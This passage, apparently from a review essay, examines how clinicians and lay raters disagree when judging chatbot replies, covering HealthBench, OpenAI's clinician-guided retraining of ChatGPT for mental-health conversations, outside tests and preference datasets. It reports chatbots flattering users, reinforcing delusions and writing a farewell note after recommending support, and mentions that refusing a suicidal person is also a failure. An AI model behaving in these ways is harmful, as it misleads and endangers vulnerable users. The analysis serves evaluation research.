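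A much larger dataset suggests that consistent leanings usually explain only a small part of clinicians' disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who had checked AI replies against written criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench test. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A physician's general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leanings on particular criteria seem to explain roughly another 8%. However, a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for a personal philosophy than a five-point scale for empathy.

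The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply, with no history and no way to ask a question. B remarked that when they rated a reply, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The HealthBench data supports this explanation. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked important information, compared with 13% when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't settle the answer, made no difference. Missing information still accounted for only about 3% of the variation. It probably matters less that the messages were invented, since all three psychiatrists read the same ones, but real users may write in ways that cause more or less disagreement.

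Low variance in the scores is another likely cause of the low ICCs. Most averages lay between 3.5 and 4.8, so many of the replies may have been about equally good. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that as AI-written clinical notes improved, the correlation between different clinicians' rankings fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43, although the clinicians had not become less consistent. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, three clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, yet kappa was only 0.27 because one verdict was so common. Low variance can't explain the 1.69-point gap on boundaries, though, because that is a difference between two averages.

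The claim that averaging and larger panels cannot resolve the disagreement is only half right, because a large enough panel would produce a stable average. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a pooled ICC of 0.53, and by the standard conversion ten similar psychiatrists would raise this to about 0.79. On boundaries, ten would reach only 0.49, and even a stable average would combine incompatible rules.

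Asking the psychiatrists to compare replies would remove some of the disagreement. If C marks every reply two points lower than A, both will still choose the same reply from any pair. Jafari and colleagues collected only scores, so their data can't show how often the psychiatrists would have preferred different replies, which matters most for a typical reward model.

### Asking the question differently

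Clinicians sometimes agree much more when the task is different. OpenAI reported 71 to 77% agreement among clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies (described in the next section), but raw percentages can't be compared directly with an ICC.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested rating formats in *CQA-EVAL* by hiring six physicians to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Physicians wrote a third of the answers, and two language models wrote the rest.

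| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

These values are Randolph's kappa, which doesn't fall when most ratings are the same, so they can't be compared with the psychiatrists' figures either. The differences within the table make sense, because a physician can check a single sentence against medical knowledge but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether it is relevant. Agreement about risks was low in both formats, probably because the raters had to notice what the answer had left out.

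The scores also depended on the rating format. Raters gave the physicians' answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when judging them whole, and 0.99 when judging single sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked these answers down for being short.

Other clinicians have agreed well on suicide risk, one of the subjects on which the three psychiatrists differed most. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed psychologists, counsellors and therapists rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with three raters per conversation. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three raters agreed on 75% of the final ratings.

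Several things besides the narrower questions may have helped the raters agree. The conversations gave more context than a single reply, and the ratings were spread widely from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". The raters all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and they received training beforehand and feedback along the way. Even so, when two raters disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a different answer on one item could change the whole rating.

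The form also settled in advance the question on which A and C had disagreed. Under its rules, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is rated suboptimal, with low potential for harm. The six clinicians only had to check whether the chatbot had followed that rule, even if they disagreed with it.

### Ways to handle the disagreement, and their costs

Asking narrower questions is the best-supported remedy. In *DistressBench*, the same three clinicians barely agreed when they rated the overall safety of a reply (kappa about 0.03) but reached 0.64 on specific criteria. The rubric for boundaries could be improved in the same way, because it mixes a question of fact, whether the reply says it comes from an AI, with a question of value, whether it should. Psychiatrists would probably agree almost perfectly on the fact, but the people who write the criteria would then decide the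 question of value, often without the raters' involvement. Narrow questions can also miss things nobody thought to include, and they take longer to answer. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer, and 239 seconds to rate it whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, with little loss of reliability.

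Discussing ratings until everyone agrees works well when someone has overlooked a dangerous dose or misread the rubric. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their panel, since A or C would have had to give up a considered position. Raters may also agree only because they defer to a senior or more confident colleague. Among Bentley and colleagues' raters, agreement did not rise with repeated feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, though it might have fallen further without the feedback. Discussion also takes up several experts' time at once, and if the panel records only its final verdict, nobody can later tell which cases the experts disagreed on.

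Developers can also keep the raters' views separate in training. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models whose preferences divide in the same proportions as the raters'. With a 60 to 40 split, three of five equally weighted reward models would prefer the plain reply and two the disclaimer. Each reward model is then used to train a separate chat model. Developers can show users several answers, merge them into one, let users choose a style, or pick a model at random for each request.

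This preserves the minority's view, but the developer has to train and run several models, and needs several judgments of each pair to estimate the split. The developer also can't identify hidden types of rater from ordinary choices between two replies. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that requires rankings of at least three replies. Picking one of the models at random may suit story-writing, but in a crisis it would leave to chance which school of psychiatry a suicidal person encounters. If the developer merges the models' answers into one, the minority's view may vanish again, a risk that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises about methods designed to respect diversity.

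The simplest remedy is to choose one clinical approach and disclose it. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they start rating, and that developers disclose whose outlook shaped the system. A model trained this way should at least behave consistently, and outsiders would know what to criticise. The choice is easier for a crisis service, whose users have similar needs, than for a general chatbot that may be talking to a curious student or to someone in immediate danger. Disclosure doesn't help a user for whom the chosen approach is wrong, and few people in distress will read about a chatbot's clinical approach before using it.

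The researchers also suggest treating strong disagreement as a warning, so that the system hands contested cases to a person or responds more conservatively. Human review is expensive at the scale of a popular chatbot, and conservative replies fit A's priorities better than B's. B objected that a safe but cold reply can drive away someone who needs help.

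## How OpenAI used clinicians to retrain ChatGPT

OpenAI also chose a standard in advance, but on a far larger scale. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The clinicians wrote and rated replies, but the method centred on written guides to good and bad behaviour, which OpenAI used both to teach the model and to grade it. ChatGPT improved on every measure OpenAI reported for these conversations, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on who did the grading.

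### From a list of harms to a retrained model

The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI first mapped the ways such conversations could do harm, then used tests, user research and real conversations to find where the risks arose. Its guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the signs to look for and both ideal and undesired replies. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained the model further, changed parts of the product, and measured again.

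One of the sample conversations shows a reply that follows the guides. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this, whereas a sycophantic model would have gone along with the delusion. It then leads the user through a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a crisis line.

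OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates still held, each of the two 0.15% groups would include about 1.5 million people.

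These cases are even rarer as a share of messages, which makes them hard to count. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 1,090 messages, only 90 of them correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

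### What the clinicians did

The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They belonged to a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs:

- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- rating the safety of replies from different models
- analysing replies from a clinical point of view
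- advising OpenAI on its general approach

OpenAI has not said how many people did each job, or how many ideal responses they wrote. It also has not said whether any of the people who rated the new model had written examples for it. If so, they may have favored replies that resembled their own.

OpenAI wrote the guides and clinicians reviewed them, so they are practitioner data in a looser sense than the ideal responses. A gap in a guide is hard to notice because the same guide shapes both the training and the test. If the guide omits a kind of harm, the model gets no training on that harm and no penalty for it in the test.

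### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI reported three sets of results, and they use different baselines.

| Area | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Estimates from real traffic, compared with the August 2025 GPT-5 | Automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% fewer undesired replies | 65% fewer | 27% to 92% compliant |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% compliant |
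| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | about 80% fewer | 50% to 97% compliant |

The automated results look the most impressive partly because they are reported as shares of good replies, while the others are reported as reductions in bad ones. In the automated results for psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The same calculation gives reductions of 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance.

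The automated tests depend entirely on OpenAI's own standard, since language models grade the replies against the company's policies (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. A new model that was no better overall but had different weaknesses would probably have scored above the August model's 27%. Results for suicide and self-harm also depend on the choice of test. On the addendum's two tests of that subject, scores rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%, which are smaller gains than the rise from 77% to 91% in the main announcement.

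The traffic estimates also rely on the guides, which define the conversations to look for and what counts as a failure. These estimates have the advantage of covering real users, but retraining wasn't the only change. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced that ChatGPT would start sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. Some of the reduction could have come from these changes.

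Of the three measures, the clinicians' ratings depend least on OpenAI's guide, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians could consult it while rating. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, with GPT-4o as the baseline. GPT-4o is the older model involved in the sycophancy incident of April 2025, which a later section covers. A weak baseline should make the improvement look larger, yet the clinicians found smaller reductions than the other two measures did.

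Their results are also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave only relative reductions. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%. If each model supplied half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania, the first fall would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

None of the three measures isolates the clinicians' contribution, because that would require a comparison with a model given the same further training without their examples or the guides they reviewed. Retraining seems to have done little harm to the model's other behavior. Most of the addendum's other safety scores rose, although the rate of invented answers on a test of short factual questions also rose, from 49% to 52%.

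### What 71 to 77% agreement means

When clinicians judged whether the same reply was desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI didn't report how often clinicians called a reply undesirable, so we can't tell whether the agreement was moderate or very poor.

At 74% agreement, the middle of the range, kappa depends on how often the clinicians call replies undesirable. If each clinician calls half the replies undesirable, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. If each calls only 20% undesirable, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because both will usually call a reply desirable, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

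| Raw agreement | Kappa if half the replies are called undesirable | Kappa if 20% are |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair". If it is using the technical label for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, 74% agreement means the clinicians called about a fifth to a third of the replies undesirable.

This much disagreement may also help explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used OpenAI's published figures to estimate the share of desired replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm at about 40% for GPT-4o, 80% for the August version of GPT-5 and 92% for the October version. The two GPT-5 figures are close to the automated scores, so the GPT-4o figure probably comes from the same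 test. If so, undesired replies fell from 60% with GPT-4o to 8% with the October version, a reduction of 87%. The clinicians found a reduction of 52% compared with GPT-4o.

If every reply has a correct label and each clinician gets 15% of them wrong at random, two clinicians would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 74% of replies, which matches the actual agreement rate. These clinicians would record a true fall from 60% to 8% as a fall from 57% to about 21%, a reduction of only 64%. Random error could therefore explain much of the gap. The rest may come from differences between the two sets of conversations, or from clinicians objecting to replies that OpenAI's guide accepts.

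### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI had already used written criteria in medicine. In 2025 it released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI made it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who tried to make models fail. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, or about ten per conversation.

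Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a user with chest pain, a reply might gain points for urging them to call emergency services and lose points for confidently blaming heartburn. A language model checks which of the physicians' criteria the reply meets, so OpenAI can grade any later model without asking the physicians again.

Borgohain and Mariathas report from OpenAI's paper that the grading model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, 55 to 75% of the time in both cases. In their own analysis, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which implies raw agreement of about 77.5%. The lower range is probably an F1 score, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even when one is much more common. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree by chance about 65% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance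 agreement, is about 0.36. They disagreed most on whether a reply should have asked for more information (30% of cases) and on emergency referrals (26%).

HealthBench also suggests that doctors may now be more useful for writing criteria than example replies. In September 2024, doctors could improve the replies of OpenAI's models by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, the newest models' replies scored higher than the doctors' own, though OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

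OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another comparison, in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at the time, above the physicians' answers. Length may have affected the ratings, since Bologna and colleagues suspected that the raters in their own study marked physicians' answers down for being short. Even so, a developer has little reason to train a model to imitate answers that physicians rate below the model's own.

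By June 2026, physicians in OpenAI's network had reviewed more than 700,000 replies, an average of roughly 2,700 per physician. OpenAI turns their comments into grading criteria. HealthBench Professional is a later test based on clinicians' own use of ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that physicians wrote both the conversations and the criteria for this test, and settled disputes in several stages.

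MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with the help of more than 80 licensed mental health experts, extends the method beyond emergencies to conversations about difficult relationships, everyday stress and supporting someone else. These are closer to ordinary chat, and professionals probably agree less about how to reply to them than about how to reply to someone in a suicidal crisis.

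### Risk that builds up over time

A request for help with a letter to a sister looks harmless unless the user has earlier written about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to catch such cases. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier messages, and it introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists again contributed mostly to the rules, advising on when to create a note, how much of the past to consider, and for how long.

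In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the rates rose by 39% and 52%, respectively, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI didn't publish the rates themselves, but a rate that rose by 50% can't have started above two-thirds, so ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the changes.

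That seems to conflict with OpenAI's October 2025 claim that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but a model could do well on the test behind that claim and badly on the 2026 test. The earlier test used conversations in which people explicitly asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, while in the 2026 test the risk became clear only gradually.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

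### What independent tests have found

The first outside results were poor. In November 2025, researchers from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK reported that ChatGPT-5 had reinforced delusions and missed signs of danger, according to OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025). A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played the patients. iAfrica reports that the chatbot went along with a character who claimed he could walk through traffic unharmed, though it sometimes gave reasonable advice on milder problems. The researchers may have tested a version that predates the October update, and two people's role-plays are a small sample.

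Later tests have been more favourable when the crisis is obvious. In April 2026, Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York and his colleagues published a test in which a simulated user called Lee grew more delusional over 116 turns. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and tried to draw Lee back from the delusion. Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* reported that the safer models also became more cautious as the conversation went on.

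A much larger study by the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026 simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. Newer models did significantly better with users in obvious crisis but still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), models increasingly combined help and harm in the same reply, such as by recommending support and then writing the farewell note the user had asked for. A grader that only checked for mention of a crisis line would pass such a reply.

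Chatbots also still have trouble with subtle signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested models on 300 role-plays about suicide, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, and found that GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies. All the chatbots did worse on eating disorders, where users often presented the problem as dieting or fitness. Eating disorders weren't one of the three areas in OpenAI's 2025 work, so this result fits the worry that models mainly learn what a guide covers. But other companies' models had the same weakness, so indirect hints may be harder to recognise.

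Progress has not been steady from one version to the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study by the makers of the rival mental health chatbot Ash, found that 12% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. The makers have an obvious interest in reporting a rate of only 0.4% for Ash, but less of an interest in showing that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. By then, OpenAI had made tests of mental health and emotional reliance a standard part of its checks before release.

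Models that are better at detecting crises may also give less safe advice. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting crises in mental health conversations (8.95 against 8.03 out of 10) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model OpenAI retrained, so this is only indirect evidence about the clinicians' work.

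A later study offers evidence on whether ChatGPT's caution comes from the model or from filters in the app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times each through the direct connection that software developers use. Overall, the chatbots answered the most dangerous questions directly 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the developer connection. Across questions of all risk levels, ChatGPT's estimated rate of direct answers was similar on the website (62%) and through the developer connection (66%). The gap was 15 percentage points for Claude and 29 for Grok.

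This suggests that much of ChatGPT's caution comes from the model's training, though a small average gap can hide larger differences on particular questions. A low rate of direct answers isn't always good, because some of the 30 questions were harmless or were requests for help, and refusing to advise a suicidal person is also a failure.

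## What lay raters see and miss

Clinicians helped retrain ChatGPT for a small share of its conversations. For most of the rest, developers have long relied on lay raters to judge which reply is better. These raters can usually recognise a comforting reply, but they often fail to notice when it agrees with a doubtful account of events. Their judgments also vary with their background, the wording of the question and the replies they are comparing. Even so, lay raters have a strong claim to decide matters of taste, politics and everyday values, which no profession certifies anyone to judge.

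### Comfort, reinterpretation and agreement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviours called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner again and must be sick of them. A Soothe reply might say that it makes sense to feel hurt, a Reframe reply might suggest that the friend is under strain, and an Endorse reply might declare that the friend clearly doesn't respect them.

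Each construct combines three narrower behaviours. A reply soothes if it accepts the user's feelings, calms them or affirms their worth. It reframes if it offers another interpretation, explains some general psychology or disputes the user's view of who is to blame. It endorses if it states as fact a guess about someone's motives or the future, agrees with the user about who is to blame, or intensifies the user's distress. Raters mark whether each behaviour is present and, if so, score its strength from 1 to 4.

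Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04), so a warm tone doesn't indicate whether a reply endorses. Endorsement can be right, for instance when someone really has cheated the user. Chi and colleagues worry about replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled, but they didn't measure whether such replies harmed anyone.

They took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one three times, once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend endorsed more and reframed less than the model without instructions, while the therapist did the opposite. The two roles' Endorse scores differed by about 0.3 standard deviations.

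Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme then scored 60 of the replies. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each adult read one post and its three replies and filled in a lay version of the same checklist. They did not know about the roles or that a model had written the replies. Each reply received about three lay ratings.

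### Where lay and expert judgments part

| Construct | Expert with expert | Lay average with expert average | Two model judges with expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

These are weighted kappas, which penalise small disagreements less than large ones. The experts agreed closely about soothing but much less about endorsement, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

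On endorsement, the average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well as the two experts matched each other. Averaging gives the lay raters an advantage in this comparison because it cancels out some individual quirks. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement (ICC 0.08) and agreed poorly on soothing (0.29) and reframing (0.27). The three psychiatrists described earlier agreed with one another no better, although they rated different replies on a different scale.

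Chi and colleagues put more weight on whether lay raters detected each behaviour at all. They counted how often a majority of lay raters marked a behaviour as present, both when the two experts had marked it and when neither had.

| Construct | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority saw it when neither expert did | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
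| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts spotted. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, suggests that the lay raters could tell presence from absence about equally well for all three behaviours, but were more reluctant to say that a reply contained endorsement. They saw soothing in almost every reply, including many where the experts saw none. A developer could catch more endorsement by acting on a single lay rater's mark instead of waiting for a majority, but this would also produce more false alarms.

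The model judges matched the experts' average better than the lay raters did on all three behaviours, most clearly on endorsement. The judges had the full rubric, with an example for every score, which may explain part of their advantage. But they may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the replies.

### Similar ratings for different replies

The lay raters also scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The averages were 2.73 for the version without instructions, 2.87 for the friend version and 2.78 for the therapist version, which are too close to tell apart. The friend version scored slightly higher for desirability (2.93, against 2.67 for the therapist version), but the differences among the three versions could be due to chance. A reward model trained on these scores would learn little preference for replies that question the user's account.

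This is not evidence that lay raters prefer agreement. Users' liking for flattery shows more clearly in the thumbs-up data behind GPT-4o, which a later section covers. Because the two roles differed only modestly in endorsement, their average ratings could be similar even if raters strongly liked or disliked endorsing replies. A better test would add one endorsing sentence to a reply and ask people which version they prefer. The raters were also judging comfort meant for a stranger, and someone whose own friend had just cancelled dinner might react differently.

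### The people behind the first preference data

Early preference data came from small groups. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose raters who wrote well because they expected good writers to be better judges of which replies were helpful and harmless. Writing well is a reasonable qualification for judging prose, but weak evidence that someone will notice a false claim or an unfounded guess about a friend's motives.

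*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons by 115 people in Anthropic's early public dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, and the dataset doesn't show who made which choice, so outsiders can't measure how well the raters agreed or check whether a few of them made most of the comparisons.

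### Safety ratings by demographic group

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

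In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when they returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. A majority of all raters also called it unsafe. Had there been only three raters, the verdict could easily have depended on who they were.

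In ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity alone, but ethnicity combined with gender mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. The groups were small, with only 24 East Asian raters across both genders. Letting ethnicity interact with the other factors raised the share of variation that the measured factors explained only slightly, from 28.1% to 29.7%. A group's average can also hide a strong reaction to particular content, such as a joke about lynching, so a demographically balanced panel may still be too small to detect it.

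The dataset also includes verdicts from in-house safety experts, who disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert saw a danger and the crowd did not, and in only 4% the crowd saw a danger and the expert did not. This resembles the pattern in emotional support, where lay raters missed what experts saw, but it may have a different cause. These experts write the guidelines that raters follow, and the questions covered matters such as promoting a brand or taking up a controversial political topic, so a lay rater who saw nothing unsafe may have disagreed with the policy instead of overlooking a risk.

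### Differences between countries and within them

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models about subjects they chose, many of them controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participants scored the replies on a slider. The models' ranking depended on where the participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States.

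Some of this is noise, since even samples of 100 people produced unstable rankings. People in different places also raised different subjects. But individuals disagreed even when they had asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. When 100 White Americans chose, Americans as a whole tended to be more satisfied than when a representative 100 chose, but non-White Americans were less satisfied. No model was most people's favourite. In the American sample, the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

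To look more closely at values, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies, some of which leaned towards tradition or security and others towards secular reasoning or self-expression. In all five countries, preferences centred on balanced replies, but a substantial share of people leaned in each direction. So nationality is a poor guide to an individual rater's preferences, and hiring a few people from each country won't capture the range of views within it.

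The replies shown to raters also limit what they can express. In English, all 21 models in the study leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith can't choose one if none of the four options does, and the dataset will record a preference for the secular reply they disliked least.

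When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies that represented diverse values, the share of four-reply sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

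### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can change the rater's task. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts three questions: which reply best fits company policy, whether most people would find a reply offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it. The first requires raters to apply the developer's view, the second to estimate other people's views, and the third to make a decision. A rater could reasonably think that most people would find a joke offensive and that the system should still be able to tell it.

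In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. In one round, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply or said they had no preference. They agreed with one another about equally well in both rounds, with kappas of 0.40 for the choices and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the scores.

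However, a student's verdicts on the same pair in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Students reversed their preference about 12% of the time, and in the other mismatches, one verdict was no preference. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other.

Some raters may have no firm preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. More data could offset inconsistent ratings if the inconsistency were random, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that it leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

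### Haste, length and pasted answers

Many crowd workers work only for the pay, which gives them a reason to hurry. Nineteen people, 15% of the DICES panel, were removed. Some had worked suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. In their analysis, Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and checked these raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. This check matters because a filter for disagreement can also remove a careful rater with an unpopular view.

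Raters also reward style. Kirk and colleagues told their models to keep replies to 50 words, yet longer replies scored higher, though length, formatting, refusals and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists a bias towards confidence, in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking or expert labels as a remedy. Lay raters are particularly prone to this bias because, when they don't know the answer, they have little to judge it by except how it sounds.

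Workers can also have a chatbot answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from mid-2025. The same short survey ran on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. It recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI. By these signs, 8% of the Prolific group had used a language model, compared with 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group.

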